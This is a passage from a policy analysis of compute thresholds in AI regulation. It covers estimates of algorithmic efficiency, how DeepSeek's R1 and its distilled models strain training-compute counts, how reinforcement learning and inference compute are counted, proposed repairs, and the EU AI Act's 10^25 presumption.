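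If Nesov is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but its duty to report safety incidents does not cover its models below the threshold. Anthropic would have to report a qualifying incident caused by Fable, but not one caused by a Claude model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, even if that model was the most capable in the world when it was released.

### How researchers measure efficiency

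Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually measure improvements in it by comparing how much compute older and newer methods need to reach the same capability. If a developer can now achieve with 10^24 operations what used to take 4 × 10^24, efficiency has improved fourfold. The name is a little misleading because the improvement may also come from better training data.

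Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model the company released in 2025. Both were trained with about the same amount of computation, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Comparing how scores rise with computation among OpenAI's models suggests that efficiency improved by a factor of two to five each year.

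For some time the standard estimate came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 published results on two long-running tests of text prediction, from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a scaling law that allowed for steady improvement over time. The computation needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months means dividing by

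2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

each year, which people usually round to three. The interval runs from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Ho and colleagues also found that growth in computation had contributed more to performance over those years than better methods had, a result that people who cite the paper against compute thresholds often leave out.

The method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given date. In fact, the best-funded laboratories tend to have both better techniques and more computation, which can distort the estimate. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate of growth could therefore be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, calls this criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the Epoch AI article.

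Most AI benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 results from 179 models. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, and predicts that an AI model will get half marks on a benchmark when the two scores are equal. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

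They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more computation, and b how good the developer's methods are. To estimate k, the researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation Meta used the same methods for models of different sizes, so differences in capability should come from computation alone. The average was 0.168, which means that ten times the computation raises a model's score by about 0.39. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year's improvement in methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying the computation by

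e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that pace, better methods alone would take about three and a half years to close the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The sixfold figure is much less certain than the equation suggests. Each Llama generation supplied only four models. The first two generations imply fivefold and fourfold gains a year, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50 times a year. Their central estimate rose to ninefold when they looked at the developers with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models. They left out models trained by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's outputs, because the computation for the final run would understate what it took to make such models.

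Other estimates vary widely around six. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how fast the computation that later developers need to match an existing capability falls. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less computation than any before them. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement falls by a factor of about 60. Epoch AI warns that such lines depend on a handful of models and can give absurd results, in one case a factor of 30,000 a year. Its own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

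The price of using a model provides a partial check on all of these. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate for open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a difficult science test. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, better algorithms cut the price of running these models by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. Running a model is different from training one, but the figure makes a gain of several times a year more plausible than a sixtyfold gain.

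### Gains that depend on scale

Each of these estimates of training gains gives a single rate for all developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, questions whether a single rate exists. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team looked for its sources. They trained small language models, removed one modern technique at a time and measured how much more computation each model then needed. Most techniques saved less than a factor of two. Together with the change in basic design from older networks, they reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7, but the improvements partly overlap.

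The missing gains seem to appear only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which was standard before 2017. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy level of text prediction, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder level. They extended the trend to the computation typical of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 operations, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012. The move to transformers and a better division of computation between parameters and training data made up 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as little as 20 times.

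The researchers projected these results over several orders of magnitude from experiments in which the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. However, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives some independent support. It found that the most valuable techniques tended to depend on scale and at best made no difference to a small test model.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is more informative about recent years. Patel and Han combined public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, trained models with up to 10^19 operations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. Since the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, the combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the estimates for large models,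 as expected if gains grow with scale. However, the experiment left out anything the leading companies keep secret, and Patel and Han think that careful selection of data may help large models less than small ones.

If algorithmic improvements save more compute in larger training runs, the compute needed for a given capability will keep falling relative to a fixed threshold, but more slowly than a constant yearly rate implies. Suppose a new method cuts compute tenfold in a run of 10^26 operations but only fourfold in a run of 10^25. A capability that used to take 10^26 operations would then take 10^25. A second method with the same pattern would start from the smaller run and cut compute fourfold, for a total reduction of 40 times instead of 100.

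### What 10^26 operations in 2023 would take now

By early December 2026, 3.1 years had passed since Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls to

10^26 ÷ r^3.1.

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that would have taken 10^26 operations with the methods of October 2023 would now take about 3 × 10^24, a reduction by a factor of about 30. If it improves sixfold a year, the same capability would take about 4 × 10^23, a reduction by a factor of about 260.

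| Gain each year | Basis for the rate | Reduction after 3.1 years | Operations needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues, for 2012 to 2023 | 10 times | 1 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues in 2024, rounded | 30 times | 3 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues in 2025 | 260 times | 4 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 1,300 times | 8 × 10^22 |
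| 60 times | MIRI's higher figure | 330,000 times | 3 × 10^20 |

The bottom row can't be right for the whole period. It implies that a single A100 chip, running at full speed for less than two weeks, could now produce a model that would have needed 10^26 operations in 2023. MIRI's figure may describe how fast the imitators that used the least compute caught up at certain levels of capability, but it does not compound for three years. Even the slowest rate uses up the entire tenfold margin that Heim and Koessler suggested for refinements after training. Threefold gains a year would exhaust that margin in about two years, and sixfold gains in 15 months.

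The middle rows assume a constant rate of progress, but the actual rate could be higher or lower. Much of the measured gain before 2023 came from the transformer, and anyone writing a rule in 2023 already assumed that models would use it. Unless an equally important advance has followed, the average rate for 2012 to 2023 will overstate later progress. Gundlach and colleagues also note that the computation used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so some of the apparent progress may come from using existing methods in larger runs.

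However, their study stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They cite an estimate that reasoning was worth as much as ten times more pretraining, though each use of the model costs much more. Progress may also have sped up recently. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That figure measures development in general, so it cannot be put into the formula, but it is a reason not to treat the sixfold rate as a maximum.

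Another assumption is that equal benchmark scores mean equal danger. Developers can train for the tests, and a small model that matches an older, larger one on multiple-choice questions may still know less about an obscure pathogen or be less reliable over a long task. If so, the compute needed for dangerous abilities will fall more slowly than the table suggests.

The capability that 10^26 operations would have produced in 2023 is also an extrapolation, because there is no model from that year to compare with. GPT-4 took only about a fifth of that number of operations. Anthropic's disclosure confirms that a model can now be at the frontier without reaching the threshold that American officials set above the largest models known in 2023. But the company gave no figure for any model, so the disclosure doesn't help to choose between the rows.

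### Why the largest developers may stay ahead

Defenders of compute thresholds anticipated the problem. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect is that a given capability costs less to produce, so more developers can afford it. Their example is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93 per cent accuracy in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer who spends as much as before gets a more capable model. The largest spenders benefit from this too, and they can use the new methods in larger training runs than anyone else.

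Suppose one developer can use 10^26 operations for a training run and another can use 10^24, and neither budget changes for 3.1 years. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the smaller developer's run becomes equivalent to 2.6 × 10^26 operations with 2023 methods, so its model can do more than the larger developer's could at the start. The larger developer's run becomes equivalent to 2.6 × 10^28 operations. It still uses a hundred times as much computation, and a threshold between the two budgets would still cover only the more capable model.

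Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in models from the developers that spend the most, and spread later. These developers' lead could widen because they have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important improvements work best in large training runs, the leaders gain still more. The lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. For example, a model that identifies handwritten digits almost perfectly has little left to gain, so smaller developers catch up.

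The argument depends on leading companies putting their advantage into a single very large training run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), computation for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth had continued for 3.1 years from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, the largest runs would now take about 3 × 10^27. Anthropic, a large spender, says most of its 2026 models used less than a thirtieth of that.

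Kaplan expects the gap between spending and the size of training runs to persist. As 机器之心 summarises the argument, a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26, even if nothing limited the speed of its internal research. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need large amounts of it to run experiments and generate data. A company could therefore lead because of its enormous spending on computation, while each of its finished models stayed below the threshold. Pilz and colleagues would still be right about who leads, but a law that counts operations for each model would not identify the leaders' models.

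How far this has already happened depends on the models Anthropic did not describe. Fable 5.2 has the highest score of any released Claude model on the company's own capability index, 179.4 against 177.4 for Opus 5.5. If it took more than 10^26 operations to train, as Nesov suspects of the Fable models generally, then Anthropic's most capable public model is above the line, as defenders of thresholds would expect. Nesov guesses that the company's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10^27. But a larger model does not always score higher, even within one company. Opus 5.5, from September, scored higher than the larger Fable 5.1 did in August (174.6). Kaplan's prediction is harder to assess because his company has been asking for a lower compute threshold since June.

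### Following the frontier or catching a fixed danger

Some thresholds are meant to follow the frontier, so that regulators examine whichever models are most capable at the time. Better algorithms alone do not make such a threshold fail. As long as the most capable models also take the most computation to train, regulators can keep the threshold near the top of the range by raising it if training runs grow and lowering it if they shrink. The threshold stops working if developers reach the frontier by using computation outside the final training run, because then no number of training operations separates the leading models from the rest.

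A threshold meant to catch a fixed danger works much less well. A model that can help an untrained person make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models appear, and each year someone can produce that ability with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses limits on training, argues that any threshold of this kind must come down as efficiency improves. The danger may also change. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading models could help defenders, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but they expect this to work less well in biotechnology, where attackers may have a large advantage.

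Lowering the threshold in step with efficiency would soon make it cover ordinary models. If efficiency tripled each year, a rule that began at 10^26 operations in October 2023 would now apply from about 3 × 10^24. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, took 1.7 × 10^24 operations to train and would be exempt. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the threshold would now be 4 × 10^23, and Qwen3-8B would be at about four times the threshold. The available evidence can't settle which rate is right, so regulators who wanted the threshold to track a fixed level of danger would not know whether to include laptop-sized models.

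American policymakers have never clearly chosen whether the threshold should track the frontier or limit catastrophic risk. Biden's order and SB 53 both describe fixed dangers, but both use a number just above the compute used to train the largest models of 2023. The same threshold can therefore succeed at tracking the frontier and fail to limit catastrophic risk.

Even so, a threshold that only follows the frontier can give governments warning of a fixed danger. If the leaders reach a dangerous capability first, a developer with a hundredth of their computation would need about 4.2 years to match it if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or 2.6 years if they became six times as efficient. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this interval to learn from the leaders what their models can do and prepare defences. The interval would be longer if small developers benefit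 less from new methods, and shorter if they can learn from a leader's outputs. If the leader publishes its model's parameters, there is no interval, because others can run the model without training one.

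## DeepSeek and the problem of what to count

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that performed about as well as leading American models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, so anyone could download it. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and each token passes through 37 billion of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

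6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is a third of the European threshold, a thirtieth of the American one, and about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. That price excludes the research and trial runs that preceded the official training run, as does the formula 6ND. More efficient methods explain much of V3's low compute total. R1, which DeepSeek released a month later, raised the separate problem of which operations to count.

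### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model, from the base version of V3, which had only been pretrained on text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an earlier experiment, R1-Zero, in which DeepSeek gave the base model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the training software adjusted the model's parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Over 10,400 rounds, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Further training made the answers more readable, and the finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent for OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

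In reinforcement learning a model has to write its answers before it can learn from them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for each token the model writes, on top of the usual six for training on it, which makes eight. R1-Zero wrote 512 answers in each round. If every answer had reached the maximum length DeepSeek allowed, the total would have been about 210 billion tokens, and

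8 × (37 × 10^9) × (2.1 × 10^11) ≈ 6 × 10^22 operations,

or 2 per cent of V3's pretraining. This leaves out the extra cost of handling long passages, but DeepSeek's records also point to a small share. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, under 4 per cent of the time for V3's pretraining. Epoch AI puts the share at a fifth, which looks much too high beside either figure. The smaller share is the more awkward one for a compute threshold, because it means that training which multiplied a test score by five hardly changed the count.

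### How distillation works

DeepSeek also released six smaller student models distilled from R1, the teacher. To make the training data, it collected problems and had a partly trained version of R1 write several answers to each. It threw out answers that were wrong, mixed languages or were hard to read, which left about 600,000 worked solutions. It added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and translation. It then trained existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family to predict this text one token at a time, much as in pretraining, and used no reinforcement learning on them. Each solution contained R1's reasoning as well as its answer, so the students learned to write out similar reasoning before answering.

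In another version of distillation, the student learns the probability the teacher gave each possible next token. This conveys more information per token, but the developer needs access to the teacher's internal calculations. An early example is DistilBERT, which according to Epoch AI kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the computation.

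DeepSeek compared its students with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both probably much larger. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
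| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat both American models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at competition mathematics but did much worse at science and programming, so it was not a better model overall. The mathematics test also favours models that reason at length, which the American models did not do. The evidence for the 70-billion-parameter student is stronger, since it equalled or beat Claude on all three tests.

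DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could have learned as much without R1. It gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 rounds of reinforcement learning, after which the model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent for the version distilled from R1. The distilled models got much of the benefit of computation that had mostly gone into training R1 and its base model.

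### The accounts of a distilled model

The 804,745 training samples averaged 5,355 tokens, about 4.3 billion tokens in all, and DeepSeek trained each student on them two or three times. With three passes, fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama took

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (12.9 × 10^9) ≈ 5.4 × 10^21 operations.

Meta had already trained the Llama model that served as the student's base. If Meta used as much text as for its largest Llama 3.1 model, 15.6 trillion tokens, that training took about 6.55 × 10^24 operations, more than a thousand times as many as the fine-tuning. Training the teacher also took computation, which most counts omit.

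| Computation | Distilled Llama, 8 billion | Distilled Llama, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 6.2 × 10^20 | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Pretraining the student's base | 7.5 × 10^23 | 6.55 × 10^24 |
| Pretraining the teacher's base, V3 | 3.29 × 10^24 | 3.29 × 10^24 |
| Total | 4.0 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 |

The larger student's count is just under the European threshold of 10^25. However, the table leaves out the later stages of V3's training and all of R1's. Adding these in proportion to their chip-hours raises the total to about 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The estimates are too rough to show whether the true total is above or below it. Depending on what a regulator includes, the count for this model ranges from 5.4 × 10^21 to about 10^25, a nearly two-thousandfold difference.

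Including the teacher's training compute does not necessarily improve the count. DeepSeek used R1 to train six students, so adding all of R1's compute to each would count the same operations six times. It would also give the 8-billion-parameter student a higher count than V3, although that student did worse than V3 in science. Dividing R1's compute among the students would be no better, because each student's share would shrink whenever DeepSeek trained another, even though the earlier students' abilities had not changed.

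It is also unclear where to stop counting. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, then used a model from the R1 series to improve the released version of V3. Some of the web pages in V3's training data also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include deliberately. Nobody could work out how much of OpenAI's computation contributed to V3 this way.

### Epoch AI's three problems with compute-based policy

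In a 2025 article, Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter grouped these difficulties into three problems. An operation may add more capability at one stage of training than at another. Developers also use computation in ways that fall outside the usual sum of pretraining and post-training. And once a model is in use, its abilities depend partly on its tools and how long it runs. The article argues that a new threshold won't be enough when the training process itself is changing, though governments could lower the threshold from time to time if better algorithms were the only change.

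As an example of unequal operations, the paper compares GPT-4o with o1, which scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond against GPT-4o's 48 per cent. The paper suggests that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10 per cent more computation. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of either model, but DeepSeek's published figures for R1 show a similar pattern.

A simple sum can leave out the computation used to produce synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. For Microsoft's phi-4, writing the synthetic data with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much computation as pretraining. Developers also use models to sort training data and build practice tasks, as the Chinese company Moonshot did for Kimi K2. Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, also require computation. For R1, DeepSeek trained one to judge helpfulness on 66,000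 pairs of responses and another to judge safety on 106,000 examples. OpenAI researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### How much compute now goes to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning used a small share of R1's training computation, but developers have since used more. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased pretraining computation about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and leading companies then shifted from larger pretraining runs to extensive reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that computation for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months in 2025. That rate could last only while reasoning training was catching up with pretraining, because a stage that started with a tenth of pretraining's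 computation would overtake it within months.

The best direct evidence on how much of total training compute should go to reinforcement learning comes from very small models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share rises from about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters to 28 per cent at 680 million. This trend supports giving reinforcement learning a larger share as the training budget grows, but it may not continue in frontier models, which are more than a thousand times larger.

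Some products go much further. Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, built its Composer 2.5 coding model on the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Composer*, a product page, puts 85 per cent of the model's computation in the training that Cursor added. This figure combines reinforcement learning with other further training, and Cursor does not give the number of operations. If the base took about as many as DeepSeek-V3, the total would be

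3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations,

more than twice the European threshold, although the base would be well below it.

As developers use more reinforcement learning, it therefore matters much more which training stages a law counts. Models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning will cross the threshold if the law counts every stage, as earlier models did through pretraining, but a law that counts only pretraining will miss most of the computation used to train them. Even a count of every stage can rank models in the wrong order of capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 and still got better results in coding and search, because it did more post-training on a smaller model. The article attributes this choice partly to time pressure and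 expected the fall in training compute to be temporary.

By 2026, companies far from the frontier were doing the same with open-weight models. *Thomson* (2026) describes models for legal and other professional work, built by further training Alibaba's Qwen models. In the developers' own comparison on professional and general tasks, the larger model came close to the best proprietary model but was clearly behind in coding. The developers report 4.6 × 10^23 operations, using the method in the European Commission's guidelines. This figure includes the grading of answers during reinforcement learning but apparently not the pretraining of Qwen. The Qwen base has 17 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3-8B, pretraining took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, and including it would make the total nine times as large. The developers also expect to build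 each new generation on their own previous one, so each new count would require another set of records.

### Compute used after training

As Hooker pointed out, a developer can also raise a model's capability after training by using more inference compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual on a request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. For mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the answers, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute could replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

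Results for individual models vary much more than this suggests. On AIME 2024, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. Majority voting raised R1's score more, from 79.8 to 86.7 per cent, and R1 had already benefited from writing thousands of tokens before each answer. Extra inference seems to help most once a developer has trained the model to use it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* likewise finds that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already sometimes solve, while more reinforcement learning can make new tasks possible.

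Tools create a similar gap. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's models much better at software work without further training by letting them run programs and consult outside sources.

Inference compute is hard to fit into a threshold because it varies with how the model is used. One user may use a thousand times more compute on a question than another. A regulator who counted it would have to choose between the typical amount and the most that anyone might plausibly use. *Beyond Training* notes that even the most detailed technical defence of the European threshold covers only training and leaves enforcement for inference as an open problem.

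### What the laws include

The AI Act has the broadest counting rule of the main laws. Article 51 refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Recital 111, part of the explanatory text before the articles, extends this to work meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify somebody else's model.

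Biden's executive order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold. California's SB 1047 would have counted it only if the starting model was above 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a developer could have started with a model below that threshold and added a great deal of training, and the bill would not have applied. SB 53 closed that gap by counting later training.

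| Rule | Fine-tuning after pretraining | Writing synthetic data | Training the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Unclear | Not included | Not addressed |
| SB 1047, California | Only if the starting model was covered | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| AI Act, European Union | Included | Included | Not addressed |
| SB 53, California | Included | Not addressed | Not addressed |

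The European clause on synthetic data makes little difference for distillation. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek kept took about 3 × 10^20 operations, a ten-thousandth of V3's pretraining. Counting the discarded answers as well would still add only a small amount. Training a model that could write those answers took far more computation.

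### Proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos support compute thresholds and want to close these gaps. For fine-tuning, they propose a cutoff so that regulators need not follow every small adjustment to every model. They start from a scaling law in which loss falls with computation raised to the power 0.15. To lower the loss by 2 per cent, the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable, a developer must multiply the computation by

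0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

an increase of 14.4 per cent. They round this up and recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute.

The rule would have left out nearly everything that made R1 and the models distilled from it good at reasoning. All of R1's training took about 5 per cent of the chip-hours spent on V3, and fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter distilled model took less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the operations used to train its base model. A rule derived from average error in predicting text does not reflect a large gain in solving problems. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that small amounts of fine-tuning sometimes have large effects, and they treat distillation separately.

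They propose two ways to handle distillation. The first is to cover any student whose teacher is above the threshold, and the first version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar clause. The second is to set the threshold ten times lower for distilled models, at 10^24 operations in Europe and 10^25 in the United States. On the figures above, the European version would cover the 70-billion-parameter student but not the 8-billion-parameter one, and the American version would cover neither.

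The factor of ten is also uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos base it largely on how much smaller student models are than their teachers, which is not the same as how much computation distillation saves. In one experiment they cite, the best students matched ordinary models with 2.5 times less computation, while another developer distilled a model with 50 times less.

They propose similar discounts for model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, at a saving of 20 to 76 per cent. They would convert the extra computation used for inference into an equivalent amount of training. A law with these adjustments would match capability more closely, but it would lose much of the simplicity that made compute attractive as a measure. Each discount would also need revising as techniques improved.

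A simpler option is a separate limit for post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposed international agreements, lists one that would cap all training at 10^24 operations and post-training at 10^23. The 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 used only about a twentieth of that post-training limit.

Some systems have no obvious total for training compute. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by Zach Harned of the law firm Fenwick, describes one in which six open models answer together, each seeing what the others wrote. It reports that the group outperformed GPT-4o on an automated test of responses, though each model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Existing laws don't make clear whether a regulator should add the six totals together.

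### Does a covered teacher solve the problem?

A defender of thresholds could reply that distillation needs a strong teacher, which will be above the threshold. The regulator would then have test results for the teacher and a good idea of what its students might do. DeepSeek's results partly support this. Every student scored below R1 on all three tests in the table, so tests of R1 would have given a rough upper limit for its students.

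But R1's training used about a third of the European threshold, so a rule covering the students of covered models would have missed R1's students. The reply is stronger when the teacher belongs to a leading company with much larger training runs. As efficiency improves, though, more good teachers will fall below a fixed threshold, as R1 did.

A rule that covers the teacher model also does not impose duties on the student's developer. If another company trains the student, the teacher's developer must still run safety tests and report incidents for its own model, but the new company may not have to do either. The teacher's test results may not apply to the student's safeguards. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that further fine-tuning of a published model can weaken its built-in protections.

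European law also has difficulty with teacher models that are kept off the EU market. Harned describes a company that trains a teacher with more than 10^25 operations, never offers it in the EU, and sells only a smaller student there. The student might fall below the compute threshold despite being nearly as capable as the teacher. Harned doubts that this would reliably avoid the law, because Article 51 also allows officials to identify high-impact models by benchmarks and other indicators. But someone would have to test the student first, and the compute threshold was supposed to identify which models to test. SB 53 is better suited to this case because it also applies to developers of unreleased models.

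### Training spread over several sites

Counting rules also work only if someone can check the total. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, that decentralized training could make this harder. Developers have ordinary reasons to split a training run among several data centres. For example, it may be easier to find two gigawatts of power in each of five places than ten gigawatts in one. SB 1047 would have made data centres verify the identity of customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model. If a customer split the work among data centres with different owners, each owner might sell too little computation for the duty to apply.

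Ball was not very worried that the leading American companies would hide their training runs, and thought it unlikely that models would be trained on millions of home computers. The chips must keep exchanging updates to the model, which is harder over long distances. Still, Ball expected progress on long-distance training because nearly everyone in AI research would benefit from it, including universities with few chips and Chinese companies under export controls.

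The AI Act and SB 53 both count a model's training operations wherever they happen, so a run of 10^26 operations split across ten sites still counts as 10^26. Decentralized training would weaken outside checks, however, because no single cloud company's billing records would show the whole run. A regulator would have to combine records from several companies or rely on the developer's own count.

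## The European Union's 10^25 line

The European Union's AI Act was out of date before the EU adopted it. In April 2021 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a draft that sorted AI systems by their intended use. The draft would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Companies that offered AI for other sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, would have had to meet strict requirements. Companies that offered chatbots would have had to do little more than make clear to users that they were talking to a machine. Intended use was a workable proxy for danger as long as most AI products did one job.

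A large language model can do thousands of tasks, and its developer need not intend any particular one. One customer may use the model to rank job applicants and another to write recipes. Under the 2021 draft, the system that ranked applicants would have been high-risk, but the company that trained the underlying model, and knew most about it, would have had very few obligations.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal. National governments had already started drafting provisions on general-purpose AI, but the rules that became law took shape in the negotiations that followed. The Parliament and the Council (which represents the governments) added a chapter on general-purpose models to the draft, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, and the final Act appeared in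 July 2024.

Legislators kept the old rules for products with a definite purpose and wrote a second set for models, with training compute as the main evidence of what a model can do. Adding more uses to the high-risk list would not have solved the problem, because legislators could no longer identify the systems that mattered by their use. They could add the second set fairly easily because the bill was still under negotiation. If ChatGPT had come out two years later, the same change would have required a law amending the Act.

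Their threshold was also low enough to cover the leading models of 2023, while the American one was above every model known that year. The data behind *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, include four models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2023 and none a year earlier. GPT-4 had used an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold.

### How the presumption works

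The Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the current text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. It is then up to the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) to prove otherwise.

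American policymakers left open whether the class of models a rule covers should change as the frontier advances. The European class is meant to follow the frontier, so a model could leave it as better ones appear. However, the 10^25 threshold used to identify the class stays the same until someone changes it.

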